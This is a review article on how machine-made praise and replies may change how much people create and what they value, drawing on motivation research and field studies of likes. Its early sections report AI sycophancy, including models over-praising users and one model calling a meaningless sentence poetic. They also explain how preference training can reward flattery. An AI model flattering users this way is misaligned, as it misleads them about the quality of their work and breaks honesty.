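# How AI-generated praise and response affect why people create and what they value

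## What machine-made feedback is and what it might change

AI-generated social feedback is praise, comments, likes, awards or replies that a machine directs at a person or something they have made. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this feedback nearly free to produce. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have begun to ask whether it changes how much people create, what they create and what they come to value. The answer also matters to AI developers, who train their systems partly on people's choices and ratings.

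The app SocialAI gives a simple example of machine-made feedback, because every account except the user's own is a program. Suppose a user chooses supporters and pessimists as followers and posts an eight-line poem about a harbour. Dozens of replies arrive at once, though no person has read the poem. The replies include several compliments on its beauty, a question about which harbour it was, and a comment that the ending is gloomy. SocialAI's listing in Apple's store advertises "infinite replies from millions of AI followers". In *When Nobody Around Is Real* (Yu, Wu and Lan, 2026), twenty people kept a diary of the app for a week, and one wrote that the replies made him "feel like a celebrity".

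Other apps also simulate an audience. In WishRoll's *status*, fictional characters follow the user, who may "become famous, or...get cancelled". The app drew a million users in a month, according to PocketGamer.biz's *how status created a million user ai social simulation in a month*. Famefy simulates a livestream in which AI generates all the comments and cheers. Only paying subscribers get direct answers to what they say aloud.

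On ordinary platforms, machine feedback appears alongside human feedback. According to Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement*, the Chinese platform Weibo launched a bot in December 2023 that comments on posts to make users more active. Meta has added automated replies to its assistant for creators (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta updates creator assistant chatbot*), and Instagram has changed its tags so that users can tell when they are dealing with an AI character (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles*). People also get machine feedback in private when they paste a draft into a chatbot and ask for comments, or talk every evening to an AI companion, a chatbot for an ongoing personal relationship, which can praise them even when they have no work to show it.

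### Praise, validation, agreement and information

Replies to the harbour poem can serve different purposes. "This is a beautiful poem" is praise, a positive evaluation of a person, their effort or their product. "It makes sense that you still miss that place" is validation, which accepts the poet's feelings without judging the poem. If the poet had remarked that rhyme is dishonest, "You're right, rhyme would have spoiled it" would be agreement. "The third line repeats the image in the first" gives information about quality, which the poet can use to revise the poem whether or not they like hearing it.

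Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, distinguish praise from related behaviours in much the same way. A model can disagree with a user while praising them excessively, or agree without praising them at all. Excessive praise and excessive agreement are both forms of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise a user more than is warranted. They judge whether praise is excessive by who the user is and how good the contribution is. Warm congratulations on a simple sum suit a five-year-old but would be excessive for an engineer. By that standard, they found excessive praise in 12 to 32 per cent of responses from four models.

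The categories overlap in some cases. "That's correct" counts as very mild praise on the scale that Vennemeyer and colleagues use, but it is also information. Praise also varies in its target. Corpus and Lepper (2007) distinguish praise for the product ("What a wonderful oil painting"), the process ("What a careful job you did") and the person ("You're a wonderful artist"), and suggest that the first two may do more for motivation than the third.

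### Motivation and how to measure it

Intrinsic motivation is doing something for the interest or enjoyment of doing it. Extrinsic motivation is doing something for a separate result, such as money, approval or status. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, divide extrinsic motivation by how far the person has accepted the reason as their own. They class a poet's motivation as controlled if the poet writes to collect replies, or to avoid feeling worthless after a week without any. A poet who writes because they think the craft is worth learning, or because writing fits with everything else they care about, is also extrinsically motivated, but this motivation is autonomous because the poet endorses the reason for writing.

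The same theory explains why praise could either raise or lower motivation. People need to feel competent, and positive feedback helps them feel that way. They also need to feel that they act on their own initiative, and rewards that feel controlling weaken that feeling. When an added reward lowers intrinsic motivation, economists call it crowding out, and psychologists call it the undermining or overjustification effect. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* describes the usual test, in which researchers reward one group for an activity that people already enjoy, leave another group unrewarded, and compare the two after the reward has stopped.

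Researchers commonly make the comparison using the free-choice measure, which is how long people continue an activity after rewards have stopped and they are free to do something else. In *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive*, the researchers gave people word puzzles and promised about half of them a bonus. At the end, participants had five free minutes to read a news site, clear the screen and wait, or do more puzzles. Their score was the share of that time they spent on puzzles.

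Researchers put results from different experiments on one scale with the effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. Suppose that everyone gets eight free minutes. The unrewarded group spends 5 of them on puzzles on average and the previously rewarded group 4, while individual times within each group have a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes. Then

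d = (4 − 5) / 2.5 = −0.4.

The minus sign indicates a decrease. If the times follow a bell curve, about 66 per cent of the unrewarded group would have times above the rewarded group's average, so the two groups overlap a great deal. If individual times had varied half as much, the same one-minute gap would have given −0.8.

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) pooled 128 studies and found that rewards given simply for engaging in a task had an effect of −0.40 on free choice, meaning what people do with their free minutes. The same rewards had an effect of only −0.15 on how interesting participants said the task was. The two measures are evidently not equivalent, so any claim about motivation has to specify which one it rests on.

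### Preferences, and systems that learn from them

A preference here is a disposition to choose or rank one thing above another. The harbour poet might prefer free verse to rhyme, or writing to watching television. An authentic preference is one that counts as the person's own under some stated test, such as whether the person would endorse it after thinking about it, or whether it came about in an acceptable way. These two tests may well give different results if the poet drops rhyme because dozens of bots praised the free verse. Philosophers disagree about which test is right, and this definition leaves that open.

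Preference learning means training an AI system on people's choices, ratings or reactions. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. In the standard form, the predicted chance that a person chooses answer A over answer B is

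1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The formula gives two answers with equal scores the same 50 per cent chance of being preferred, while an answer that leads by one point has about a 73 per cent chance. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If raters even slightly prefer answers that open with a compliment, compliments raise the score. The formula also treats every choice alike, whether the rater would stand by it on reflection or made it while feeling flattered.

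### Three outcomes that can move separately

Machine feedback might change how much people create, what they create, or what they value. The available experiments give good reason not to treat any one of these as a measure of the others. The amount people create is the most tempting substitute because platforms can count posts.

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures. They told about half of them that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the rest that a graduate student would, with a dollar for each caption in the top 30 per cent. People writing for ChatGPT produced more: 251 characters per caption against 229. Human graders even gave their captions a slightly higher average mark, 5.07 against 4.97 out of 9. But those graders liked long captions, and once the researchers held length constant, both the humans and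 ChatGPT rated the captions written for a human judge as better. Anyone who had counted only characters would have called the AI judge an improvement. (The experiment concerns paid assessment, and praise may act differently.)

In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) also found different effects on effort and product. They taught 148 adults to draw with computer code. One language model wrote all the feedback, but some learners believed it came from a teaching assistant. Those learners spent longer on the work than learners who waited equally long for feedback labelled as AI (d = 0.61), though the result narrowly missed the stricter threshold the researchers had set for multiple tests. The code from learners who believed in the teaching assistant was not reliably more complex. Among learners whose feedback was labelled as AI, code was more complex when the feedback took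 60 seconds to arrive instead of 5, but the delay made no difference to time spent.

What people value about creating can change even when they keep making the same kind of work. In the first study of *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), creators described work they had made alone and work they had made with AI help. Writing and visual art were the most common kinds in both groups, in nearly equal numbers. Yet people reported less authenticity and less intrinsic motivation for the AI-assisted work, and the drop in intrinsic motivation was more than twice as large as the drop in extrinsic motivation. The study provides little direct evidence about feedback because it examined AI help with making work, not responses to finished work. But it does show why counting finished works would miss changes in what people value. The harbour poet could go on writing the same poems at the same rate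 and still come to judge each one by the replies it gets.

### What the machine's reply replaces

The effect of AI feedback depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a poet writes four poems a month when nobody answers, five when bots answer and six when friends do. The same bot replies would add one poem a month if nobody answered before, but would reduce the total by one if they replaced replies from friends.

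The makers of these apps have in mind a comparison with getting no reply at all. TechRadar's *SocialAI makes you the most important* presents guaranteed replies as a solution for people who are bothered when their posts get no comments. Even a bland reply may give someone with no audience a reason to write again.

The little evidence on how approval feels suggests that people enjoy praise from a machine less than praise from a human. Almog and colleagues asked their caption writers how happy a high score from their assigned judge made them, apart from the money. The average was 4.41 out of 5 with a human judge and 4.09 with ChatGPT. The gap is modest, but the human judges were strangers grading captions, and praise from a friend or a teacher means a good deal more.

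Machine praise may do the most harm when it replaces honest criticism. In a test by Vennemeyer and colleagues, a user presented as a teacher gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", which sounds profound but means nothing. The model replied that it had "a poetic, contemplative quality". A writer who hears that instead of "this doesn't mean anything" may feel better and write more, but won't learn the one thing that could have improved the next attempt. Studies that compare machine praise only with silence cannot detect this harm.

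### Why findings about human feedback may not carry over

Decades of research on praise and rewards concern people responding to other people. Machine feedback differs in several ways, and each is a reason to doubt that the older findings apply to it unchanged.

A bot answers in seconds while a friend takes hours, and Morris and Maes's result on delay suggests that waiting itself can change what people make. Bots can also leave far more comments. A poet who gets a hundred comments from people knows that a hundred people stopped to read, but the number of bot comments reflects only a software setting. Some diarists in Yu and colleagues' study enjoyed the many comments at first but soon gave up trying to read them all.

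Machine-made feedback is plentiful because it is cheap. Almog and colleagues spent $11.67 and a day's work on a script to have ChatGPT grade every caption in their experiment. The three graduate students who graded the same captions took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. A platform could never pay people to praise every post, but it can afford to have software do it as long as the praise keeps users posting.

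The diarists complained most often that the replies were all alike, sometimes word for word, even when they chose different types of follower. Giving every poem the same praise gives the poet no reason to write one kind over another, so it might increase how much poets write without influencing what they write. But a model that consistently praised free verse more than rhyme could nudge millions of writers toward free verse at once, which no single human critic can do.

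Finally, a bot has no reputation at stake. An editor who raves about a bad poem loses some credibility, and that risk is part of why an editor's praise is valuable. In *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, Henderlong and Lepper concluded that praise may raise intrinsic motivation, lower it or leave it unchanged, and that it is beneficial only if the recipient finds it sincere. On that account, machine praise should have little effect. But Vennemeyer and colleagues cite experiments in which praise from computers affected people's mood and judgement even when they knew it was insincere, and other work suggesting that users seldom suspect an AI of praising them for strategic reasons. People could dismiss a bot's compliment because the bot has nothing to lose, or trust it because the bot seems to have no ulterior motive.

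## Laboratory experiments on rewards and praise from people

In the 1960s most psychologists expected a reward to add to a person's existing interest in an activity. Paying someone who enjoyed puzzles would make them do more, and after the payment stopped they would eventually return to their old rate. Edward Deci, a social psychologist working on his doctorate, suspected they would end up below it. He reported three small experiments in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), two with money and one with praise, and research on crowding out grew from them.

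### Paid puzzles, headlines and drawings

Deci's first experiment, described in *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019), had 24 students assemble Soma puzzles, sets of blocks that fit together to match a picture, in three sessions on different days. Partway through each session the experimenter left for eight minutes, supposedly to fetch materials. The students could carry on with the puzzles, read magazines or do nothing, and a hidden observer timed how long they spent on the puzzles. In the second session Deci offered half of the students a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third he told those students the money had run out.

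Between the first session and the last, the paid group's free puzzle time fell by 77.6 seconds relative to the unpaid group's, or about a sixth of the break (Lavorata, 2013, *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*). Lavorata treats this as a clear drop, but Ryan and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Deci's theory, acknowledge that it was only marginally significant. With twelve people in each group, a few restless students could have produced the difference.

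The second experiment took place at a college newspaper, where two teams of four students wrote headlines on separate shifts. After four ordinary weeks, Deci paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks and then stopped. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team hardly improved after the payments stopped and its members tended to be absent more often. Deci took speed as a sign of interest, which is questionable because a student who loved writing headlines might spend longer on them.

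In his third experiment, Deci gave the puzzles to another 24 students and used praise instead of the dollar. When students in the praised group solved a puzzle, they were told that they had done very well and that many others had not finished it. When they failed, they were told that the puzzle was very difficult and that they had been making good progress. Over the sessions, the students who heard no praise spent less of their free time on the puzzles, while the praised students spent about the same amount. Praise therefore appeared to prevent a decline in intrinsic motivation rather than raise it, though psychologists often cite the experiment as evidence that praise raises it. Even this preventive effect is uncertain, because the two groups differed before any praise began, and arts students seem to have reacted differently from technical students. *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic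 motivation* (Calder, 1975) described several methodological problems with Deci's experiments.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published the best-known study of this kind in 1973. They worked with children aged 40 to 64 months at a nursery school on the Stanford campus. Some children agreed to draw with magic markers to get a fancy certificate, others drew first and then received the same certificate as a surprise, and a third group neither expected nor got one. Afterwards the researchers watched the children's free play through a one-way mirror. Children who had drawn for the certificate spent 8.59 per cent of the time drawing, compared with 16.73 per cent for children who got no certificate. (Lavorata, who gives these figures, describes them as percentages of children, but Lepper and his colleagues measured time.) Henderlong and Lepper report that children who got the certificate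 as a surprise showed no such drop. Since both rewarded groups received the same certificate, the loss of interest seems to have come from drawing in order to get it.

All the puzzle and drawing results rest on the free-choice measure, but people can keep at something without enjoying it. *Ego-involved persistence* (1991) reports three experiments on people who treat a task as a test of their own worth. They sometimes carried on in their free time without reporting the interest or sense of choice that normally goes with intrinsic motivation. In the last experiment, they tended to persist less than others after positive feedback and more than others when they got no feedback. A poet may therefore keep posting without a response because they are anxious for a verdict, and stop after a compliment because that was all they wanted.

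### Why a reward might reduce interest

Deci and Richard Ryan developed cognitive evaluation theory, which has guided most of this research. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) explain in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* that every reward has an informational aspect, which can make people feel competent, and a controlling aspect, which can make them feel that they are acting for the reward. Feeling competent helps only if people also feel that they are acting freely. The balance between the two aspects depends on what a person has to do to get the reward. Payment for just turning up is neither informative nor controlling. Payment for working on a task is controlling and gives people almost no information about their ability, so nothing offsets the controlling effect. Payment for doing well is the most controlling kind but can also be the most informative. Praise is usually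 informative, but it can control people much as money does once they start doing things in order to be praised.

Lepper and his colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that people often infer their own motives as an outside observer would, from their behavior and the pressures on them. A child who draws for a certificate has an obvious reason for drawing, and so concludes that the drawing itself was not the attraction. The name "overjustification" refers to this surplus of reasons. The explanation is harder to apply to young children, because kindergarteners asked about imaginary children who received rewards tended to assume that the reward made a child like the activity more. Yet rewards undermine interest at that age too. Henderlong and Lepper answer that even preschoolers discount their own interest when the situation is concrete and matters to them. If so, children may make this inference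 without being able to put it into words.

The contrast account needs no theory of motives at all. Puzzles without a dollar seem dull after puzzles with a dollar, so people turn to something else for a while. One would expect such a letdown to fade. Deci and colleagues checked this by grouping experiments on children according to how long after the reward the researchers had measured free choice: immediately, within days, or after at least a week. The effect lay between −0.40 and −0.53 in every group and was, if anything, strongest after the longest wait. Praise is also awkward for the contrast account, since Deci's students lost their praise in the final session just as the others lost their dollars, and their interest held up. (Praise may simply be less conspicuous than cash, so that people miss it less.)

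Learning can itself be rewarding. In a more recent paper, *The role of rewards in motivation*, Bardach and Murayama (2025) describe a loop in which people notice a gap in what they know, become curious, fill the gap and enjoy having filled it, which makes them more likely to look for the next one. The knowledge they gain keeps the loop going because it raises new questions, makes the subject seem more important and lets them understand harder material. An outside reward can get someone started who would otherwise never enter the loop. A child who writes stories only for stickers still learns something about stories. Once the loop is running, however, a conspicuous reward can interrupt it. People start to wonder whether they are doing the activity for the reward, and they enjoy it less after the reward ends than they did before it was introduced.

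This contradicts self-determination theory, which includes cognitive evaluation theory. Its proponents accept that people can come to endorse an outside reason for doing something, but deny that such a reason ever turns into enjoyment. Bardach and Murayama think it can, because the brain handles both kinds of reward in much the same way. They admit they have little direct evidence. In one experiment they cite, people who were promised a bonus expected to enjoy the next task less but enjoyed it more. In another, by Acland and Levy, people who received incentives to exercise continued to exercise more after the incentives ended. Neither result is evidence about the later interruption. The older experiments were unlikely to detect any benefit from rewards at the start, because Deci and Lepper deliberately chose activities that people already liked.

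### What 128 experiments add up to

In *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan sorted 128 experiments by type of reward. They included only those that used the usual test of crowding out, with a task that was at least reasonably interesting. Of these, 101 measured free choice and 84 measured how interesting people said the task was. The averages below come from Deci and colleagues' 2001 summary.

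| Reward | Free choice (d) | Self-reported interest (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards together | −0.24 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Praise and other positive feedback | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Tangible rewards | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Tangible, unexpected | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Tangible, not tied to the task | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.21 (not significant) |
| Tangible, for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
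| Tangible, for finishing it | −0.44 | −0.17 |
| Tangible, for doing it well | −0.28 | −0.01 (not significant) |

(The 1999 paper gives −0.36 on free choice for finishing a task. The difference does not change the picture.)

An effect of 0.33 is modest. If free-choice times follow a bell curve, about 63 per cent of people who heard praise would spend more free time on the task than the average for those who heard none, compared with 50 per cent if praise had no effect. The average effect was larger for college students (0.43) than for schoolchildren (0.11, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.34). The schoolchildren's average rests on only seven experiments, and its interval includes both no benefit and a benefit as large as the overall average.

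Unexpected rewards did no harm, as in the drawing study. Deci and colleagues add that praise in experiments is nearly always unexpected, which may be one reason it seldom does harm. If they are right, the average of 0.33 describes unexpected praise and may not hold for praise people have learned to expect.

The effect of praise depended most on how it was given. In a supplementary analysis of five experiments, informational praise raised free choice by 0.66, while controlling praise lowered it by 0.44. The two kinds can differ by only a few words. In one study that Henderlong and Lepper describe, adults who had found figures hidden in a picture heard either "You did very well on that one" or the same sentence with "just as you should" added. In another, the controlling version told people that most of the data so far had been useless, but "if you keep it up I'll be able to use yours". In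 both studies, informational praise raised motivation above that of people who heard no praise, while controlling praise left it unchanged, so the negative average must come from other experiments. The confidence interval for that average runs from −0.82 to −0.07. The evidence that pressure removes the benefit of praise is fairly strong, but there is little evidence that controlling praise is worse than no praise.

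Deci and colleagues counted symbolic rewards, such as trophies and the nursery school's certificates, as tangible rewards alongside money and prizes, although a certificate has no monetary value and conveys only approval. It is therefore hard to say whether a like or a badge counts as a tangible reward or as praise. Both resemble certificates because they are standard tokens that people can expect and collect, but a like also resembles praise because somebody seems to have approved of the work. The classification matters a great deal because the average effect was −0.34 for tangible rewards and 0.33 for praise. Experiments with points and badges have not resolved the question. Bardach and Murayama cite one in which quizzes with points and a team leaderboard raised intrinsic motivation, and another in which points and badges reduced participation in an online learning task. In a third, removing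 pay lowered intrinsic motivation and removing the game elements did not, but the difference between the two effects was not reliable. Most such studies add badges, stories, avatars and competition all at once, so it is unclear which of them had the effect.

People also get unequal numbers of likes, and the experiments give some reason to worry about that. In most studies of rewards for good performance, every participant got the full reward, as though everyone had done well. In six comparisons, some people got less than the full reward and the comparison group got no feedback. The effect was −0.88, the largest in the analysis. People who got a small reward also learned that they had done badly, so the figure combines the effects of the reward and the bad news. On real platforms, people usually get both together.

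### The dispute over the averages

Cameron and Pierce had pooled the same literature in 1994 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that rewards did not reduce intrinsic motivation overall. They wrote that "teachers have no reason to resist implementing incentive systems in the classroom" and recommended abandoning cognitive evaluation theory. Three critical commentaries followed in 1996, and Cameron and Pierce replied that none of the critics had reanalysed the data. The same year, Eisenberger and Cameron described the undermining effect as largely a myth. Deci, Koestner and Ryan did their own meta-analysis partly to answer this challenge.

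Deci and colleagues accused Cameron and Pierce of mixing interesting tasks with dull ones, choosing unsuitable comparison groups and counting measurements taken while the reward was still available. Cameron and Pierce also excluded about 20 per cent of the effects as outliers, compared with 4 per cent in the new analysis. Every undermining effect on free choice remained when Deci and colleagues put the dull tasks back in, even though people can't lose an interest they never had. The other decisions must therefore account for most of the disagreement.

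An overall average is of little use when different types of reward have opposite effects, and Deci and colleagues call it, in a sense, meaningless. Their own average of −0.24 combines 92 experiments on tangible rewards with only 21 on praise. With equal numbers of each, the overall average would have been close to zero, and a reader might have concluded that rewards make no difference.

The disagreement later narrowed but did not end. In a 2001 meta-analysis, Cameron and colleagues found that rewards tied to how well people performed either raised intrinsic motivation or made no difference, whereas Deci, Koestner and Ryan had found that they lowered it on average. Bardach and Murayama cite a meta-analysis by Lehtivuori (2023), alongside Deci, Koestner and Ryan's from 1999, as evidence that rewards undermine intrinsic motivation. The two camps hardly differ on praise. Henderlong and Lepper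 list four meta-analyses, including those by Cameron, Pierce and Eisenberger, in which praise tended to raise intrinsic motivation.

The averages still deserve some caution, because the experiments that Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled date from 1971 to 1996, before psychologists commonly registered their plans in advance. If striking results were easier to publish, the true effects, both positive and negative, are smaller than the averages. However, Deci, Koestner and Ryan also entered zero where a paper gave too little information to calculate an effect, which pulls the averages towards zero.

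### When praise from people helps

Henderlong and Lepper tried to find out what separates praise that helps children from praise that harms them, which an average across experiments does not show. They found very little research on sincerity, the first condition they considered, and what they say about it is mostly informed speculation. They suggest that effusive or sweeping praise is hard to believe. For example, a child who is told "You're such an angel!" may remember stealing cookies that morning and doubt the praise. Some psychologists think that when praise is far from a child's own opinion, the child becomes self-critical or even fails on purpose to bring the two back into line.

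Lepper and his colleagues observed expert tutors and found that the least effective ones praised most effusively. Brophy's research, which Henderlong and Lepper discuss, found that classroom teachers often praise pupils because the pupils have asked for it, and that such praise has no correlation with achievement. Neither finding shows that praise caused poor results, since tutors may praise more when a lesson is going badly.

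Recipients are not especially good at spotting false praise. Until about the age of eight, children tend to take insincere remarks at face value, and Henderlong and Lepper note that even adults have trouble detecting flattery when it is about themselves. (Whether people find a machine's praise sincere is a separate question, which researchers have tested directly.)

Sincere praise can discourage people if it implies that they have low ability. Meyer and colleagues showed this in 1986 with two learners who solved the same problem. The teachers, who were working for the experimenters, had supposedly seen both learners' scores on an earlier ability test. They praised one learner warmly and told the other only that the answer was correct. Because the teachers seemed so pleased by an ordinary success, the praised learner typically concluded that the test had gone badly, and felt worse than the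 learner who got no praise. When children aged 4 to 12 watched a similar scene on video, the older ones thought the praised pupil was less able, but the younger ones thought that pupil was abler. Henderlong and Lepper doubt that two pupils often do equally well and get such different treatment in front of each other, so praise may imply less about ability outside the laboratory.

Praise also affects how people explain their successes, which in turn affects how they respond to a later failure. Mueller and Dweck (1998) gave fifth-graders a set of problems and told them all that they had done very well. They also told some children that they must be smart and others that they must have worked hard, and said nothing more to the rest. After a harder set, the experimenters told the children that they had done "a lot worse". Children praised for being smart then enjoyed the problems less, gave up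 sooner and performed worse than those praised for effort. The type of praise also changed what the children wanted from the activity. Those praised for being smart became more concerned with proving their ability, while those praised for effort became more concerned with improving it.

Ability praise had better results in other experiments, at least while things went well. Koestner and colleagues (1987) found that college students spent more free time on a task and chose harder challenges after praise for ability than after praise for effort. Schunk (1983) found that third-graders praised for ability learned more and felt more capable. Neither study tested how people responded to failure, which is when Mueller and Dweck found ability praise to be harmful. Henderlong and Lepper also point out that undergraduates who take part for course credit may find it slightly embarrassing to be told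 how hard they are working.

Every child in Mueller and Dweck's experiments was praised at the start, so the results show that praise for ability is worse than praise for effort, but not that it is worse than no praise. Henderlong (2000) included children who got only neutral feedback, such as "You finished both puzzles". The others heard praise for the person ("You are a great puzzle-solver!") or for the process ("You're finding really good ways to do this!"). The children then failed at another puzzle, and weeks later Henderlong observed how much they played with the puzzles in their normal classrooms. Among preschoolers, process praise worked best, and person praise worked better than neutral feedback. Among older primary-school children, process praise again helped, while person praise lowered girls' intrinsic motivation and left boys' unchanged. Process praise is the safer choice in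 these experiments, but the common advice to praise effort and never talent is too simple, because the harm from person praise depends on age and perhaps on sex.

Henderlong and Lepper's remaining conditions are that praise should leave people feeling that they act for their own reasons, build a sense of competence without relying too heavily on comparisons with others, and convey standards that a child can reach. Yet some of the evidence for praise comes from experiments that made such comparisons. Deci told his students that many others had failed to finish the puzzle, and one of the experiments on informational praise used the line "Compared to most of my subjects, you're doing really well". Part of the benefit that psychologists attribute to praise may come from people learning that they did better than others.

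### Praise that always comes

Praise in laboratory experiments is brief and rarely expected. Henderlong and Lepper remark that researchers find it very hard to devise praise that people expect and that still seems natural. An app that compliments every post easily provides such praise, so expected praise is the most important kind for understanding machine feedback, but these experiments covered it least.

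The closest study involves preschoolers and kefir, a drink similar to yoghurt. Over four weeks, Birch and colleagues (1984) gave some children a snack or a movie ticket whenever they drank it, and told others "You're a really good taster. Good job." A comparison group got as many rewards without having to drink anything for them. By the end, the comparison group liked kefir more than they had at the first tasting, while the other two groups liked it less, by about the same amount. Henderlong and Lepper attribute the effect of praise partly to repetition, since after four weeks the children must have expected it. Preschoolers trying an unfamiliar drink are very different from adults writing a poem, but the study shows that praise can have the same effect as a bribe once it becomes routine.

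The theories above were not designed for praise that is constant, expected and given regardless of quality, so applying them to such praise is inference. None of them predicts that people will create less while the praise continues. Deci never disputed that rewards motivate people while they last, and the theories differ only on how much motivation remains after the rewards stop.

Under cognitive evaluation theory, praise for every post most resembles a reward for working on a task, because the user has to post to get it. But good and bad poems earn the same compliments, so the praise gives the user no evidence of competence that could offset the feeling of writing for the replies. Tangible rewards given on those terms had an average effect of −0.40 on free choice. Praise might do less damage than prizes, particularly if the bots never press for another poem. If a companion compliments its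 user whether or not they have written anything, the praise is closer to a reward for turning up, and the theory predicts little effect on their writing. The contrast account implies a slump only when the user leaves the app or starts posting to people who answer less often, and the slump should pass.

Mueller and Dweck's results suggest that praising a user's talent could do harm that appears only after the first real setback. If the bots keep calling the user a gifted poet, a rejection from a magazine would look to the user like evidence that they never had the gift. Praising the user's revisions would do less harm in this respect, but the bots would have to detect whether the user had revised anything.

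The theories differ most on beginners. On the self-attribution account, someone who has written for years without an audience has good evidence that they enjoy writing, while a newcomer who has received dozens of compliments on every post has little reason to think they write for the sake of the poems. Beginners should therefore be the most likely to stop writing when the replies stop. Bardach and Murayama's account implies that beginners have the most to gain from replies, which may keep them writing long enough to become curious about how poems work. Experienced poets already have an interest in poetry, which the replies could interrupt. Even on this account, the benefit has to come from what beginners learn by writing, because praise that is the same for every poem teaches them nothing about poetry.

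## Field studies of likes, comments and awards from people

Most laboratory experiments on praise and rewards end within days. Social media users receive approval for years on things they chose to make, and platforms record every post and every like. But these records alone can mislead researchers about whether likes cause people to post more. For example, someone on holiday posts more photographs and gets more likes that week, even if the likes caused none of the posts. The most reliable studies therefore give extra feedback to people chosen at random and compare them with people who got only the usual amount.

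### How much people post

Because Facebook can't make people like their friends' posts, the experiment in *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs* (Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy, 2016) varied how easy it was to respond. For three weeks in 2012, the researchers changed how the posts of 48.9 million adults looked to their friends. The comment box was either already open or opened only after a click, and earlier comments were either displayed or only counted. The more inviting layouts raised feedback by 0.2 to 1.3 per cent. Because the people who wrote the posts would have noticed only the responses, the researchers attributed any change in their later behaviour to those responses.

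In an experiment on Facebook, receiving 10 per cent more feedback led people to write an estimated 0.7 per cent more posts. At that rate, someone who posts 100 times a year would post one extra time if their feedback rose by about 14 per cent. The same increase led people to give others 1.1 per cent more likes and comments. The experiment could not show why. People may have opened Facebook more often to read their comments, and posted because they were there.

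Eckles and colleagues also estimated the effects without using the experiment, by comparing users who happened to get more or less feedback. Even after they adjusted for past activity, the estimated effects on posting and on feedback to others were four to six times as large as in the experiment. This is a good reason to distrust effect sizes estimated only from records of likes.

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analyses a much stronger intervention, which Twitter made in 2021. Twitter ranked tweets by how likely each reader was to respond to them. For two weeks it multiplied the scores of tweets from 1.6 million users by 16, so that more people saw them, and left the tweets of another 3.2 million users alone. In the two weeks after the boost ended, the boosted users wrote 38.9 tweets on average, compared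 with 38.3 for the others, and spent about 1 per cent longer on the platform.

Boosted users received an average of 724 likes, replies and retweets, against 269 for the rest, but the median was 8 in both groups, so a small number of popular accounts must have collected most of the extra responses. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how each user would react to one more response, based on their past activity, followers, country and other characteristics. They estimated that one extra response keeps the average user on Twitter for 8.4 more seconds over the following two weeks. For the most responsive 1 per cent, the average is 2.36 minutes, about 20 times as much as for everyone else. The average effect on posting is one more tweet for every 24 extra responses, and the median effect is about a fifth as large.

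These individual figures are less certain than the comparison between the two groups. A simpler method gave one more tweet for about every 670 extra responses. The researchers reject that method because it assumes that everyone reacts the same way, but the large gap between the estimates shows how much they depend on the model. Living in Mexico adds 1.94 minutes to a user's predicted reaction, other things being equal, far more than living in any other country in the model. The responsive minority may therefore partly reflect events in Mexico that month. Boosted users may also have gained followers, which could have encouraged them to tweet for longer than extra likes alone would. The researchers found no sign that this distorted their results but could not rule it out.

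Mummalaneni and colleagues measured activity after the boost had ended, which makes their experiment the closest of these to the laboratory test of crowding out. They found that boosted users' activity did not drop below the control group's. But these users still received ordinary likes, so the experiment does not show what people do when approval stops.

Behance, Adobe's network where artists and designers show their work, is a better setting than Facebook or Twitter, where posts are not necessarily creative and many take seconds to write. In *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing*, Huang and Narayanan (2020) studied 658 users with a project that Behance's curators considered good enough to feature. Over two months in 2015, they featured the projects of a random half and held back the others. Featuring put a project on the front page, gave it a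 permanent badge and notified the artist's followers. In the first week, featured artists received 43 per cent more views, 66 per cent more "appreciations" (Behance's likes) and 87 per cent more comments than they otherwise would have.

The featured artists also published projects at about twice their usual rate that week. Two findings suggest that they were not just clearing a backlog while people were looking. Publishing did not dip below its normal level in the next three weeks, as it would have if artists had only published existing projects sooner. And among the 138 users who had linked their accounts to Adobe's design software, featured artists spent about 28 per cent longer in the software in the first week. This second result is rare evidence about making work and not just posting it, but with so few people it met only a lenient statistical threshold.

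Four weeks after being featured, artists were still getting 28 per cent more appreciations than usual, but Huang and Narayanan could no longer detect any increase in publishing. They suggest that artists get used to a higher level of recognition, although a small lasting increase would be hard to detect among a few hundred artists who publish only occasionally. Once the researchers accounted for the extra views and appreciations, they found no separate effect of the badge itself, so artists apparently responded to other people's interest and not to the platform's endorsement. This analysis is weaker than the experiment because the researchers did not assign views and appreciations at random.

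Awards have had less consistent effects. Mummalaneni and colleagues report that awards did not significantly change people's later activity in experiments by Restivo and van de Rijt (2014), who studied Wikipedia editors, or by Gallus and colleagues (2020). They suggest that the samples may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit, or that some people may have responded well and others badly. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2023), who found that a digital badge from a platform led people to post more but, for a while, to read less.

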